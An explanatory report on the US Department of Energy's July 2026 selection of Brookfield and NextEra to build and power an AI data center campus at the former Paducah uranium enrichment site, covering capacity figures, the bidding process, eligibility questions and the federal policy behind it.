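# The US Department of Energy's selection of Brookfield to develop the Paducah AI data campus

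## The Paducah site and what was announced in July 2026

On July 29, 2026, the US Department of Energy announced that it had selected Brookfield, a New York-based investment firm, to develop and operate an artificial intelligence (AI) data center campus on federal land at Paducah, in western Kentucky. It also selected NextEra Energy to build and own the gas-fired power plants and batteries that would supply the campus. The land is part of the site of a uranium enrichment plant that closed in 2013 and that the department is still cleaning up. An AI data center houses specialized computers that companies use to train AI models and run them for users. The computers and their cooling equipment need a great deal of electricity, which is why much of the announcement concerned power plants.

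The department selected Brookfield after a Request for Offers, which invited companies to build and power AI data centers at Paducah. Its cleanup office made the request public in November 2025 (Department of Energy, *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, 2025). In July 2026, the department announced a partnership with five companies and utilities and put the private investment at more than $100 billion (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). It described the project as part of American Energy Hubs, its initiative to use former nuclear sites for power generation, AI and manufacturing.

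The five partners issued their own release the same day, NextEra Energy's *DOE Site in Western Kentucky Revitalized with Data Center Campus* (2026). The department and the companies agree on who would do what, but only the companies wrote that the department had selected Brookfield "to lease land" as well as to develop and operate the campus, and that the whole project still depended on contracts to be negotiated. The department did note that the electricity contract needs state approval.

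### The five parties

Brookfield invests money for institutions and individuals in infrastructure, energy, real estate, private equity and credit, and reports more than $1 trillion under management. It would finance, build and operate the data center, but it does not develop leading AI models. The partners call the project the Paducah American Energy Hub, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* says they expect the campus to run computation for the country's most advanced AI companies, without naming any. Brookfield would therefore be the landlord of whoever eventually uses the computers and, if it signs a lease, a tenant of the federal government.

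NextEra Energy, based in Juno Beach, Florida, owns Florida Power & Light, the largest electric utility in the United States. Its affiliate NextEra Energy Resources would build the gas plants and batteries at Paducah and, according to the department, upgrade existing transmission lines.

Brookfield would get its electricity through two cooperatives, which are utilities owned by their members. Big Rivers Electric Corporation would supply the power wholesale. It generates or buys power in bulk and sends it over high-voltage lines to three local cooperatives in 22 counties of western Kentucky. One of the three, Jackson Purchase Energy Cooperative, a rural utility that now has a little over 23,000 members, would sell the power to the campus as a retail customer.

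The campus could draw up to 1,800 megawatts (MW), about 1.6 times the total capacity Big Rivers now has to serve more than 120,000 homes, farms, businesses and industries. Big Rivers owns 936 MW of its 1,114 MW and gets the rest by contract, according to a profile of the cooperative that NextEra Energy and its partners published. It could not serve the campus from its existing plants, so the plan includes new supply. The Kentucky Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, oversees both cooperatives and must approve their power contract with the campus.

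Paducah Power System, a municipal utility with about 22,500 customers and a regional fiber network, has the vaguest role. The department calls it a "community partner" and the companies call it a "community supporter", but neither specified what it would do. Under the announced arrangement, the other parties would generate, transmit and sell all of the campus's power.

### What the enrichment plant left behind

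The government built the plant in the 1950s to produce uranium for nuclear weapons, and the plant later made fuel for nuclear reactors, according to Spiess in *Brookfield, Partner Coalition Plan $100B Data Center Campus in Western Kentucky*. It shut down in 2013. The site covers roughly 3,550 acres, is still entirely government-owned, and faces decades of decontamination, according to the Associated Press in *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (ABC News, 2026). The surroundings that the plant's enrichment method required are still useful, but the equipment is not, because the industry now regards that method, gaseous diffusion, as obsolete.

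Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically the same but slightly heavier. To separate them, operators turned the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and forced it through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are lighter, so they move slightly faster and pass through more often. This advantage depends on the square root of the ratio between the two molecular weights, 352 and 349, which is about 1.0043, so one barrier can raise the proportion of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43%. Enriching natural uranium to the roughly 4% that a typical power reactor needs takes more than 400 passes even in theory, and working plants used well over a thousand.

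Each of those stages needed a compressor to push the gas onward. The compressors ran day and night, which required transmission lines that could carry an unusually large industrial load. Compression also heats the gas, and removing that heat took large volumes of water. At Paducah, an on-site treatment plant drew water from the Ohio River, and the original design allowed for 30 million gallons a day. The stages filled very large buildings, which needed level ground, roads and surrounding space.

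A modern data center likewise needs a large, steady supply of power, a way to remove heat, and a large tract of industrial land. The department and the companies both cite Paducah's transmission capacity, water infrastructure, fiber connections and available land as reasons for choosing the site, and the companies argue that these let work begin sooner.

It is hard to judge how much time the existing power lines and waterworks would save. Neither the department nor the companies announced how much power the lines can carry, and the planned upgrades imply that the lines will not suffice as they are. The old waterworks are far larger than the project would need. The companies expect the data center and the gas plant together to use less than five million gallons a day, partly because the data center would circulate its cooling water in a closed loop. In their fact sheet (Paducah American Energy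 Hub, 2026), they describe reusing the waterworks only as a possibility.

### What the capacity figures measure

The announcements contain four main figures for equipment, all in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). It measures the rate at which electricity flows, much as miles per hour measure speed. The amount delivered over time is measured in gigawatt-hours. A plant that produces one gigawatt for three hours delivers three gigawatt-hours.

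| Planned equipment | Announced figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Campus, utility capacity | up to 1.8 GW | The most power the whole campus could draw at one moment |
| Campus, compute capacity | over 1.2 GW | The part of that power available to the computers |
| Gas-fired plants | up to 2 GW | The most power the plants could generate at one moment |
| Batteries | up to 2.6 GW | The fastest rate at which the batteries could release stored electricity |

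ABC News reported a rule of thumb that one gigawatt can supply about 750,000 homes. By that measure, the campus at full draw would use as much power as 1.35 million homes.

The gap between the two campus figures, up to 0.6 GW, is power that does not reach the computers. Cooling uses some of it, and some is lost as heat when equipment converts current from the grid into the form the computers use. Part of the gap may also be reserve, but the companies gave no breakdown. "Compute capacity" is a measure of electricity here. The number of calculations the campus could perform would depend on the chips, which the companies did not specify.

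The project's generating capacity is 2 GW, all of it from gas. In their release, NextEra Energy and its partners wrote that "up to 4.6 GW of dedicated generation resources" would back the campus, but that total includes 2.6 GW of batteries, which only store electricity from a power plant or the grid and return it later, with some loss. The gas capacity exceeds the campus's maximum draw by 0.2 GW, or about a tenth of the plants' output.

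A battery's power rating also does not show how long it can run, and neither the department nor the companies gave a duration. If the Paducah batteries could run for four hours at full power, a common design, they would hold 10.4 gigawatt-hours and could supply the entire campus at its maximum draw for a little under six hours. With the campus at full draw and the gas plants at full output, only 0.2 GW would be left for charging, so a full charge would take more than two days. In practice, the batteries would have to charge from the wider grid or at times when the campus was drawing less than its maximum.

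This fits the companies' stated purpose for the batteries. According to the Paducah American Energy Hub, the data center would use them to avoid straining the grid when local consumption peaks. They would charge when power is plentiful and supply part of the campus's load in the busiest hours. This helps the grid, but it shifts electricity from one hour to another without adding to the total.

The department's statement that generation and storage together would exceed the campus's needs is therefore correct if their capacities are added together. The project could send a good deal of power to the region for a few hours. But it could send at most 0.2 GW around the clock with the campus at full draw, and less whenever a gas unit was down for repair.

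These figures are for the finished project. The companies expect the first parts of the data center and the batteries as early as 2028 and the gas plants as early as 2032, so the campus could run for some years on power from elsewhere.

### Selection, lease, power contract and construction

Developing the campus takes four steps. The department selects a company, the company and the department sign a lease, the cooperatives and the campus agree on a power contract, which the state commission approves, and then full-scale construction can begin. The parties can negotiate the lease and the power contract at the same time and complete them in either order, but a developer would be unlikely to commit tens of billions of dollars without the right to use the land and an assured supply of electricity.

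The selection is the only step that the department and the companies have announced as complete. It makes Brookfield the department's negotiating partner but does not transfer any land. The same was true earlier in July, when the department picked the contractor Amentum for a similar project at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The Associated Press reported that Amentum was chosen to negotiate a lease.

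Under a lease, the government keeps ownership of land and a company may use it for a set time on set terms. In July, the companies described the Paducah project as "subject to negotiation and execution of definitive documentation", meaning that the binding contracts had not yet been signed. Some other accounts sound more definite. Tamborrino (2026), in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, reported that the hub "will be built" at the site. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Announces New American Energy Hub at Paducah Site* (2026), published on August 4, referred to about 785 acres of "leased land". The department probably meant land that it intends to lease, since it reported no signing and the companies had described their contracts as still open less than a week earlier.

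*Back to the future* (Barber, 2025) reported in August 2025 that the department had signed a lease for 100 acres at Paducah with a California nuclear startup that plans a new enrichment plant there. Brookfield, on the public evidence, has only the department's agreement to negotiate a contract for its land.

The power contract was also outstanding in the autumn. Big Rivers filed its long-term resource plan with the Kentucky Public Service Commission on September 29, 2026. Niemeyer (2026) reported in *Western Kentucky utility projects keeping its existing fossil fuel-fired power plants* that the cooperative counted 31 inquiries from data center customers, five of which had moved beyond "initial stages". Those five included the Paducah campus, announced two months earlier, and a proposed data center at a former aluminum mill in Hancock County. Niemeyer mentions no signed agreement and no request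 for the commission to approve one.

News from NextEra in October leaves a little more doubt. Its chief executive, John Ketchum, said on an October 21 earnings call that the company had secured definitive agreements for three federally backed energy hubs. Penrod (2026), in *NextEra Energy secures $5.7B to support federal energy 'hub' projects*, places two of them in Texas and Pennsylvania, with backing from the Japanese government and the US Department of Commerce. *NextEra Energy Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) places all three in those two states, which would rule out Paducah, but a short earnings summary is weak evidence for this. Even if the third agreement concerns Paducah, it would cover NextEra's part of the project and would not by itself give Brookfield a lease.

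Construction depends on decisions the companies have yet to make. In their FAQ, the partners in the Paducah American Energy Hub call the project "proposed" and say it is in its early stages, with technical and environmental studies under way. The data center would stand on the old plant's site. The gas plants and batteries would go nearby, but the companies have not decided where. The department expects construction to end in 2031, while the companies expect 2032.

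## How the department chose Brookfield

The department chose a developer for Paducah nearly 16 months after making a general inquiry about its land. On April 7, 2025, it published a request for information, in which an agency asks companies for comments rather than bids before deciding whether to offer anything. The request named 16 department sites that might host AI data centers, including Paducah. According to *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, a guide for developers from the law firm Perkins Coie, the department wanted advice on building data centers faster, on energy technologies and on working with private operators.

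On July 24, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright cut the list to four sites: Paducah, Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The April replies had helped the Department of Energy choose, according to its *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025). The department explained the choice only in general terms, calling the sites well situated for large data centers and new power plants. It hoped to have partners by the end of the year.

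To carry out presidential orders on AI and energy, the department then opened bidding for each site separately. It opened bidding for Idaho on September 9, for Oak Ridge and Savannah River on September 30, and for Paducah on October 31. Offers for Paducah were due on January 30, 2026, too late to meet the year-end target. The department announced its selection on July 29, 2026, about six months after that deadline.

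### What the department offered

The Office of Environmental Management, the department's cleanup office, ran the Paducah competition. It issued the Request for Offers on October 31 and announced it on November 4. Companies had until November 14 to submit questions.

On December 18, the office held an industry day, online and at Paducah, where it explained the rules and showed companies the land. Only US citizens could join the tour. Local leaders also talked to the companies about economic development and power supply, so they were helping to promote the site more than seven months before the department named a developer.

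Sweetspot, a website that tracks federal contracts, has summarized the terms in the attachments to the Department of Energy's *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer*. The department proposed to lease all or part of about 785 acres on the western side of the site, a little over a fifth of the whole. Much of that land was used for recreation under a license to Kentucky's wildlife agency (Barber 2025, *Paducah data center solicitation issued by DOE*). The department offered no funding. Bidders would pay to build, run and eventually dismantle their projects, and would have to arrange their own grid connections.

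The department gave bidders figures for the existing power supply that it left out of its July 2026 announcement. The site was using about 10 MW. The department expected that it could easily raise this to 82 MW and that three power lines beside the property could support more than 500 MW for a data center. It also cited an electrical capacity of 3,000 MW, which probably refers to the load the enrichment plant's power system once served. Brookfield's proposed campus could draw 1,800 MW, more than three times the 500 MW figure, so the winning bidder would need large upgrades to the grid connection as well as new power plants.

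### Who could bid and how the department would judge

A bidder had to be organized under US law, have a physical place of business in the country and be majority-owned domestically. It could propose any of three kinds of project:

- an integrated project, with an AI data center and new power generation planned together;
- a phased project, with the data center and the generation arriving in stages;
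- an energy infrastructure project, which would supply power without including a data center of its own.

The department used the same three categories at all four sites, according to Perkins Coie. It wanted new power generation to accompany the computers in every case, but a data center company could partner with another company that would build the power plants.

Brookfield's arrangement with NextEra fits that description. It also looks phased, since the first computers could start about four years before the gas plants. The department has not disclosed which category it applied, or whether Brookfield and NextEra made a joint offer or separate ones. Its July release lists a separate selection for each company, which fits either case.

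The department told bidders that it would give equal weight to four criteria: "project success", "experience and capabilities", "budget and financing", and "regulatory compliance and siting". Each bidder had up to 50 pages to make its technical case. In its November announcement, the department summarized the test as technological readiness, financial viability and detailed plans for obtaining permits.

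The four criteria carried equal weight, so about half of the assessment concerned the bidder's record and finances, and the other half concerned the project itself. This would have helped a company of Brookfield's size. A young reactor company might have had a more novel design but would have struggled to show that it could finance a campus. Neither the rent nor the source of energy was a separate criterion, although the department may have considered both under the four it used.

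The department also wanted data centers built quickly. According to Perkins Coie, the department expected a data center to take six to 18 months to develop and one to two years to build. A project selected in July 2026 would then be complete between early 2028 and early 2030. The first part of the Paducah campus could meet this schedule, but the whole campus, due in 2031 at the earliest, would not. The department may have had a smaller project in mind when it wrote the schedule. For power plants, it asked only that the timing follow good commercial practice for the technology, so a gas plant in 2032 did not violate its requirements.

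Each bidder had to pass a separate national security check of its foreign connections, to determine whether a foreign government or company could influence it. A bidder could fail this check even if technical reviewers rated its project the best. The department also told companies that it would review any lease involving foreign ownership, and that a tenant would need the department's written consent before transferring rights to a company under foreign influence.

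### Why ordinary procurement rules did not apply

The department told bidders that the competition did not fall under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs how agencies buy goods and services. The department was instead looking for a tenant, under laws that let it lease out its property, including a 1993 provision for land it no longer needs at sites that are closing. Perhaps for that reason, it posted the request on the government's contracting website as a "special notice".

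The difference matters most to the companies that lost. After a typical large competitive purchase, an unsuccessful bidder can ask for a debriefing, in which the agency explains how it rated the bid and why the winner did better. The bidder can also protest to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, and a prompt protest usually stops work on the contract until the office rules. Both rights are tied to federal purchasing, so a company that lost at Paducah could not count on either, though it might still find grounds to sue.

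The department had published its selection criteria and their weights, but it had promised only to consider offers and perhaps enter negotiations. It could choose one bidder, several or none, and it later chose none at Oak Ridge.

### The preference for nuclear power

In its Request for Offers, the department encouraged new energy technologies, especially nuclear and geothermal power, and promised favorable consideration to projects that paired an AI data center with new nuclear generation. Barber reported that the department had in mind small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories, and even smaller microreactors. The department also mentioned underground thermal storage. The project it selected would run on gas, with batteries, and the announcements include no reactor.

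The choice did not break the rules, because the department had stated only a preference for nuclear power and had said the land was also open to other kinds of generation. But it has not explained why the preference did not prevail, and the public record fits several explanations. Perhaps no company made a credible nuclear offer, or one did and the reviewers marked it down on financing or readiness. Or the preference may have had little effect because the reviewers applied four equally weighted criteria, none of which was about the type of energy.

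While bidding was still open, Perkins Coie pointed out the main difficulty, which is that new nuclear plants take far longer to build than data centers. A developer that wants to sell computing soon therefore needs another source of power in the meantime. The firm thought smaller reactors might do better because they take less time to build. However, they have almost no commercial record in the United States, and lenders know much more about gas plants.

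Speed explains the department's choice at Paducah less well than it first appears, because the campus will probably need power from elsewhere until the gas plants start. A reactor would have left a similar gap, though probably a longer and less certain one.

The department's other choices also rely on gas, so it evidently accepts gas as the way to power these campuses in the near term. At Savannah River, it selected a project that would begin with gas and move to nuclear power later. At Portsmouth, a former enrichment plant in Ohio, its partner plans 10 GW of new generation, of which at least 9.2 GW would burn gas. Unlike the Savannah River project, Paducah has no announced plan for a later nuclear stage.

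### Brookfield's Canadian parent

Brookfield clearly has a place of business in the United States. It is harder to establish whether Brookfield is majority US-owned, partly because the department named only "Brookfield", the name of a group of companies.

An Associated Press report carried by ABC News identified the selected company as Brookfield Asset Management. The investment manager moved its head office from Toronto to New York in 2024 but remained incorporated in British Columbia. After a reorganization in early 2025, Toronto-based Brookfield Corporation owned about 73% of the investment manager's shares. Judging by its direct majority owner, Brookfield Asset Management was Canadian-controlled when bidding opened later that year, unless the group had changed its structure again.

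The offer may still have been eligible. Investment managers usually set up a separate company for a large project and bring in money from funds, pension plans and other investors. If Brookfield made its offer through a US company with mostly American investors, that company could meet the ownership rule even though a Canadian-controlled manager ran it. Eligibility also depends on how far up the chain of ownership the department looks. Brookfield Corporation's shares trade in New York as well as Toronto, and many of its shareholders are American.

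Neither the department nor Brookfield has named the entity that made the offer, and the department has not published the result of its foreign-influence check. The department presumably found the bidder eligible, since it selected Brookfield. No public evidence shows that Brookfield broke the ownership rule, but outsiders cannot check how it complied. The lease may answer part of that question, because it must name the tenant.

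The department has been willing to work with foreign investors elsewhere. Its partner at Portsmouth belongs to the Japanese group SoftBank, but that project does not appear to have gone through a competition with the same ownership rule. Bidders at Savannah River did face the rule, according to the summaries of *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure and Energy Generation on DOE Land* from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons.

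### Rival bidders, reasons and Barr's support

The department has not disclosed how many offers it received for Paducah, who made them or how they scored. It gave no reason for preferring Brookfield. The advantages it listed in its July release were those of the site and would have applied to any bidder.

The NNSA released an attendance list for its December 2025 industry day at Savannah River that included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and NextEra Energy Resources. NextEra was therefore looking at the department's program before the Paducah deadline. But attending did not commit a company to anything, and the list does not show who bid in Kentucky.

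It is also unclear whether any losing bidder objected. The Associated Press mentioned no protest when it reported the selection, and neither did Pounds four weeks later in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. This is weak evidence that none did, because neither report was about the bidding and a losing company might have complained privately.

US Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, said he "personally advocated with the Secretary to help make the project happen." In the same statement, which the Department of Energy included in its July release, he thanked Wright and said he had spoken with state and local officials who strongly supported the investment.

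Barr did not say when he approached Wright, whether the department was still comparing offers, or whether he mentioned Brookfield. "The project" could mean Brookfield's proposal or any data center at Paducah. Members of Congress often press agencies for investment in their states. Barr's words show that Wright heard from a political supporter of the project as well as from the officials who reviewed the offers, but not that Barr changed the result. The department has not said whether Wright made the final choice himself.

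Barr also credited Wright with securing a long-term federal commitment to back the project. He did not say what it was, and the department describes the investment as privately funded.

### How the other sites compare

Until the offers came in, Paducah went through a similar process to the other three sites on the July 2025 list, but the outcomes then differed.

| Site | How the department sought a developer | Offers due | Known outcome | Planned power |
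|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah, Kentucky | Request for Offers | January 30, 2026 | Department selected Brookfield and NextEra, July 2026 | Up to 2 GW of gas, plus batteries |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Request for proposals | Early December 2025 | NNSA selected Amentum to negotiate, July 2026 | About 2 GW, gas first and nuclear later |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Request for proposals | December 1, 2025 | Department turned down all proposals for now, August 2026 | None |
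| Idaho National Laboratory | Request for applications | November 7, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | No competition mentioned | None announced | Partnership with SoftBank and AEP Ohio, March 2026 | 10 GW, at least 9.2 GW of it gas |

Savannah River is the closest match to Paducah. The NNSA took offers until early December and then kept quiet about them. Asked about timing in January, a spokesperson said the agency does not share timelines for contract awards (Salem, 2026, *RFP for Savannah River data centers closed, proposals being assessed*). On July 20, nine days before the Paducah announcement, the NNSA selected the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1 GW data center (NNSA, 2026). It did not name rivals or release scores either, so withholding those details at Paducah was not unusual for this program.

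The NNSA wrote in its release that selection was not a final lease award and that any agreement would depend on successful negotiations, permits, and safety and security reviews. The department's Paducah release had no such warning about the lease, so a reader of both could easily conclude that Paducah was further along.

A company could follow the whole procedure and still not get a site, as happened at Oak Ridge. The Department of Energy had offered two areas there, promoting them partly for being close to a national laboratory. Pounds reported in August 2026 that the department had received proposals by the deadline but was turning them down for the time being. Ben Williams, a department spokesperson, told him that the department would concentrate on completing and signing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. Williams gave no other reason and did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

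Size may have played a part. The two Oak Ridge parcels came to 245 acres, less than a third of what the department offered at Paducah. Other industries also want land at Oak Ridge. The department's *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State* (2026), published three weeks before Pounds's report, presents Oak Ridge as a center for the nuclear industry, with companies planning to enrich uranium, make reactor fuel and build microreactors. They and other businesses on former federal land in Oak Ridge have announced about $10 billion in investment. The department may see less need for a data center there, though Williams did not say so.

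Idaho had by far the most land. The department had identified about 44,000 acres there and would prioritize projects with innovative energy, including advanced reactors, according to its *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*. It planned to announce selections by December 19, 2025. In its summer 2026 announcements about the other sites, the department named no developer for Idaho, and it is unclear whether it has chosen one.

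The Idaho terms do clarify what the department meant when it told bidders it would provide no funding. Holland & Knight (2025), another law firm, noted that applicants there could still seek federal loans through the department's lending office, separately from the lease. The NNSA likewise told Savannah River bidders that federal financing might be available. A project without a federal grant could therefore still borrow from the government, although neither Brookfield nor the department has announced such a loan for Paducah.

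Portsmouth was not among the four sites that Wright chose in July 2025, yet it had a partner before Paducah or Savannah River did. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), issued on March 20, does not mention a competition. The department announced the project jointly with the Department of Commerce and linked it to a trade and investment agreement with Japan, which would supply $33.3 billion for the gas plants. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, would develop the site and work with the utility AEP Ohio on new transmission lines.

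In its July release, the department described Paducah as building on the Portsmouth partnership model. Both projects would put a very large data center on the grounds of a former enrichment plant, using private money and new gas generation, with local utilities as partners. But Brookfield came in through an open request with published criteria, while SoftBank's Portsmouth project grew at least partly out of an agreement between governments. Paducah combines the bidding process of Savannah River with the kind of project the department had already accepted in Ohio.

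In a March fact sheet, the Department of Energy (2026) wrote that it "is leasing" land at its Portsmouth site in Ohio to a company affiliated with SB Energy. Five months later, by Williams's account, it was still working to complete and sign the leases at both Portsmouth and Paducah. Its August 4 reference to "leased land" at Paducah was therefore almost certainly premature too.

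## The federal government's reasons

The Department of Energy has often explained why it wants an AI campus at Paducah, but not why it preferred Brookfield. Its officials and the White House argue that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI, that new data centers should come with new power plants, and that the government should use idle land while it cleans up old nuclear sites. When the department opened the bidding in November 2025, it cited three of President Trump's executive orders, on AI leadership, energy and data center permitting. Only the permitting order told the department to offer land to developers.

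### AI as national power

According to the Department of Energy's *Powering America’s AI Future*, a web page about data centers, the nation that leads in AI "controls technological advancements, economic development, and military power." If that is right, a country that comes second would lose sales, and its armed forces and companies might come to depend on a rival's technology. Large data centers take years to build, so a government that waits until it has fallen behind cannot catch up quickly. Because companies choose sites for profit, the government has a reason to help them build at home.

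Energy Secretary Chris Wright made a similar argument at the Global Energy Forum, where, according to Texas Scorecard's *US Energy Secretary*, he said that the United States, "not China", must lead in AI and that this mattered for national security. When he named Paducah as a possible site in July 2025, the Department of Energy quoted him calling the effort "the next Manhattan Project", after the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. The comparison is loose, because the government paid for the Manhattan Project and owned what it produced, whereas private companies would pay for the Paducah campus and own its computers.

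Trump's order on AI leadership, signed on January 23, 2025, made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. It also called for an AI Action Plan within six months, as MeriTalk reported when the plan came out that July. The order gave the Department of Energy no task involving land.

In *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House described a race for "global dominance". The plan, reproduced in full in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends that agencies with large landholdings find sites for data centers and power plants to run them. Wright announced his four sites the day after the plan was released.

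In the plan, the White House called the United States the world leader in data center construction, computing hardware and AI models. It identified electricity as the country's weakness, so the case for Paducah as a response to China depends heavily on the power plants.

### New data centers, new power plants

The White House wrote in *America's AI Action Plan* that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly expanded its grid. This overstates the problem for electricity, because US output roughly doubled between the mid-1970s and the mid-2000s, then barely grew for well over a decade. Wright was closer to the record when, according to Texas Scorecard, he told the forum that electricity production had hardly grown over 20 years in which oil and gas production rose.

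Electricity demand is rising again. On its data center page, the department cites an estimate from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that data centers could use 11.8% of the country's electricity by the end of the decade, with scenarios from 9.5% to 15.3%. If developers only connect to the existing grid, they compete with homes and factories for the same supply. The department therefore wants projects to bring new power plants, preferably ones that operators can run whenever needed, an approach it calls "energy addition".

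In Brookfield's copy of the July 2026 release, Wright called the companies' plan for Paducah a "crucial roadmap" for building AI infrastructure without passing the costs on to nearby communities. The Department of Energy tied the project to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Tamborrino describes as nonbinding.

Trump signed *Unleashing American Energy*, the energy order that the department cites, on his first day in office. According to the lobbying firm ML Strategies, the order's main actions were to end a pause on natural gas exports, cancel several of President Biden's orders, and tell agencies to review permitting and environmental policies that stood in the way of energy production. These instructions favor gas plants in general but do not direct the department to put data centers on its land.

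Gas fits the administration's wider energy policy. In the AI Action Plan, the White House recommended quickly connecting "dispatchable" power sources, which operators can turn up or down on demand. It also favored newer sources such as advanced geothermal and nuclear power. In slides published by the National Academies, the department described three phases of development it originally expected at Paducah, which would include AI data centers and advanced nuclear power. The project it selected has no nuclear phase, so Paducah could add to the country's power supply but would do little for new energy technology.

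A more serious weakness is that the gas plants are due about four years after the first computers. At first, the campus could add to demand without adding any generation, which "energy addition" is supposed to prevent.

### Idle land and the American Energy Hubs

Tim Walsh, the assistant secretary who runs the Office of Environmental Management, said in the July 2026 release that his office was "intently focused" on returning federal land to productive use. The cleanup at Paducah will take decades whether or not anyone builds there, and the department argues that a lease would let part of the site attract investment, jobs and tax revenue in the meantime. Walsh told workers at the site that the office was "advancing environmental cleanup with urgency" as it redeveloped the land, according to the Department of Energy.

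Trump gave the department its instructions in *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), an order he signed on July 23, 2025. He told the Energy and Interior departments to identify suitable sites, consult industry, offer companies permission to use the land, and consult the Department of Commerce about which companies should receive that permission. The order covers data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power, and the Paducah campus could draw 18 times that. Trump also told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to identify contaminated land, including Superfund sites, that such projects could reuse.

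The department's own version of this policy is American Energy Hubs, the initiative to reuse former nuclear sites. Walsh presented it to state, tribal and local representatives at a meeting described in the Department of Energy's *Walsh Lays Out Vision for American Energy Hubs at Intergovernmental Meeting* (2026), published on June 30. His office posted a video, *Announcing American Energy Hubs* (2026), on July 24, five days before the Paducah announcement. The department's announcements do not give a separate budget for the hubs or rules for choosing them.

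The Department of Energy had already opened the bidding at Paducah and announced its Portsmouth partnership before it began calling both sites hubs. Reuse at Paducah had also begun by then. In the department's *DOE Leaders Embrace Paducah's Role in New Wave of Energy Abundance* (2025), officials described agreements to provide companies with land and some of the material left over from enrichment. They said this was "turning liabilities into assets".

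The department treats Oak Ridge as proof that this approach works. Its cleanup office has transferred more than 2,500 acres there to the community, according to the department, and businesses have since announced large investments. But Oak Ridge is an imperfect guide to Paducah, where the government would keep the land and lease it for a single very large campus. The transferred land in Tennessee drew many companies, and most of the prominent ones are in the nuclear industry.

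People who deal with these sites stressed at Walsh's June meeting that his office should keep a strong focus on cleanup, according to the department's account. The department has said only that the campus and the cleanup at Paducah can proceed together. It has not published evidence that the campus would speed up or pay for the cleanup.

### What Biden had already ordered

The plan to put AI data centers on federal land is older than the Trump administration. On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, Biden signed *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). He told the Energy and Defense departments to each look for at least three sites by the end of February, invite proposals by the end of March and announce winners by the end of June. Construction was to begin by January 1, 2026, and the data centers were to be running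 at full capacity by the end of 2027.

Like Trump, Biden wanted to keep the country ahead in AI for national security, and he wanted developers to pay for new power so that other customers' bills would not rise. The main difference was that Biden told the departments to write a long list of conditions into any lease, as far as the law allowed and the departments judged them to be in the national or public interest.

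| Lease condition in the Biden order | What is publicly known at Paducah |
|---|---|
| New clean power, matched hour by hour to the data center's use | Gas plants, due about four years after the first computers |
| Federal standards for physical security, cybersecurity and supply chains | Bidders had to submit security plans; the department has not published Brookfield's |
| Joint research with the government's AI Safety Institute to assess the risks of AI models | None announced |
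| Government access to the AI models for national security, at market terms or better | None announced |
| Plans to offer spare computing to startups and small firms | None announced |
| A share of advanced chips made in the United States, or a plan to qualify such chips for use | None announced |

Under Biden's order, gas plants counted as clean power only if they captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide and stored it permanently. The companies have announced no carbon capture at Paducah. The order also required the developer to have enough new clean power when the data center began running, which the Paducah schedule would not allow. Unless officials had waived those terms, the project could not have gone ahead in its present form.

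Trump revoked Biden's order in the same July 2025 order that told the department to offer land. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House said Biden would have "saddled" developers with diversity and climate requirements. The clean power rule was a climate requirement. The listed lease terms contain no diversity requirements, though Biden did tell officials to consider bidders' labor standards and to favor at least one qualified group of smaller companies. Trump's order contains none of the Biden lease terms in the table and leaves the department to set its own.

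Some of Biden's plan survived under Trump. The department published its first inquiry about Paducah in April 2025, while Biden's order was still in force, although it presented the inquiry as part of Trump's AI policy. The Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) set targets of starting construction by the end of 2025 and operating data centers by the end of 2027, close to Biden's dates. It also suggested that tenants might have to pay for all construction and grid upgrades, as Biden had required. For examples of lease terms, it referred companies to a program begun under Biden for power projects on department land. Perkins Coie noted that both parties have supported the effort to reuse old industrial sites.

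### What federal land adds

In the April request, the department listed three potential advantages of its land: access to power infrastructure, secure locations, and the chance to work with its research facilities. Paducah has power lines, though they would need large upgrades, and far more room than some of the laboratories listed with it. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, for example, offered 110 acres for a 1 GW data center.

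Private factory sites can also have strong power lines, and the data center proposed for the former aluminum mill in Hancock County would reuse such a site. Perkins Coie thought Paducah's existing grid connections made it particularly appealing but regarded grid access as one of the greatest risks for large new power plants on federal land.

Federal ownership of the site may give a developer more freedom in choosing a power supplier. In answers to bidders, summarized by Sweetspot, the Department of Energy wrote that the site lay outside any utility's certified territory and that the Atomic Energy Act gave the department broad powers there. Elsewhere in Kentucky, a company must usually buy electricity from the utility that serves its area. The announced plan makes little obvious use of this freedom, because a local cooperative would sell the power under a contract that needs state approval.

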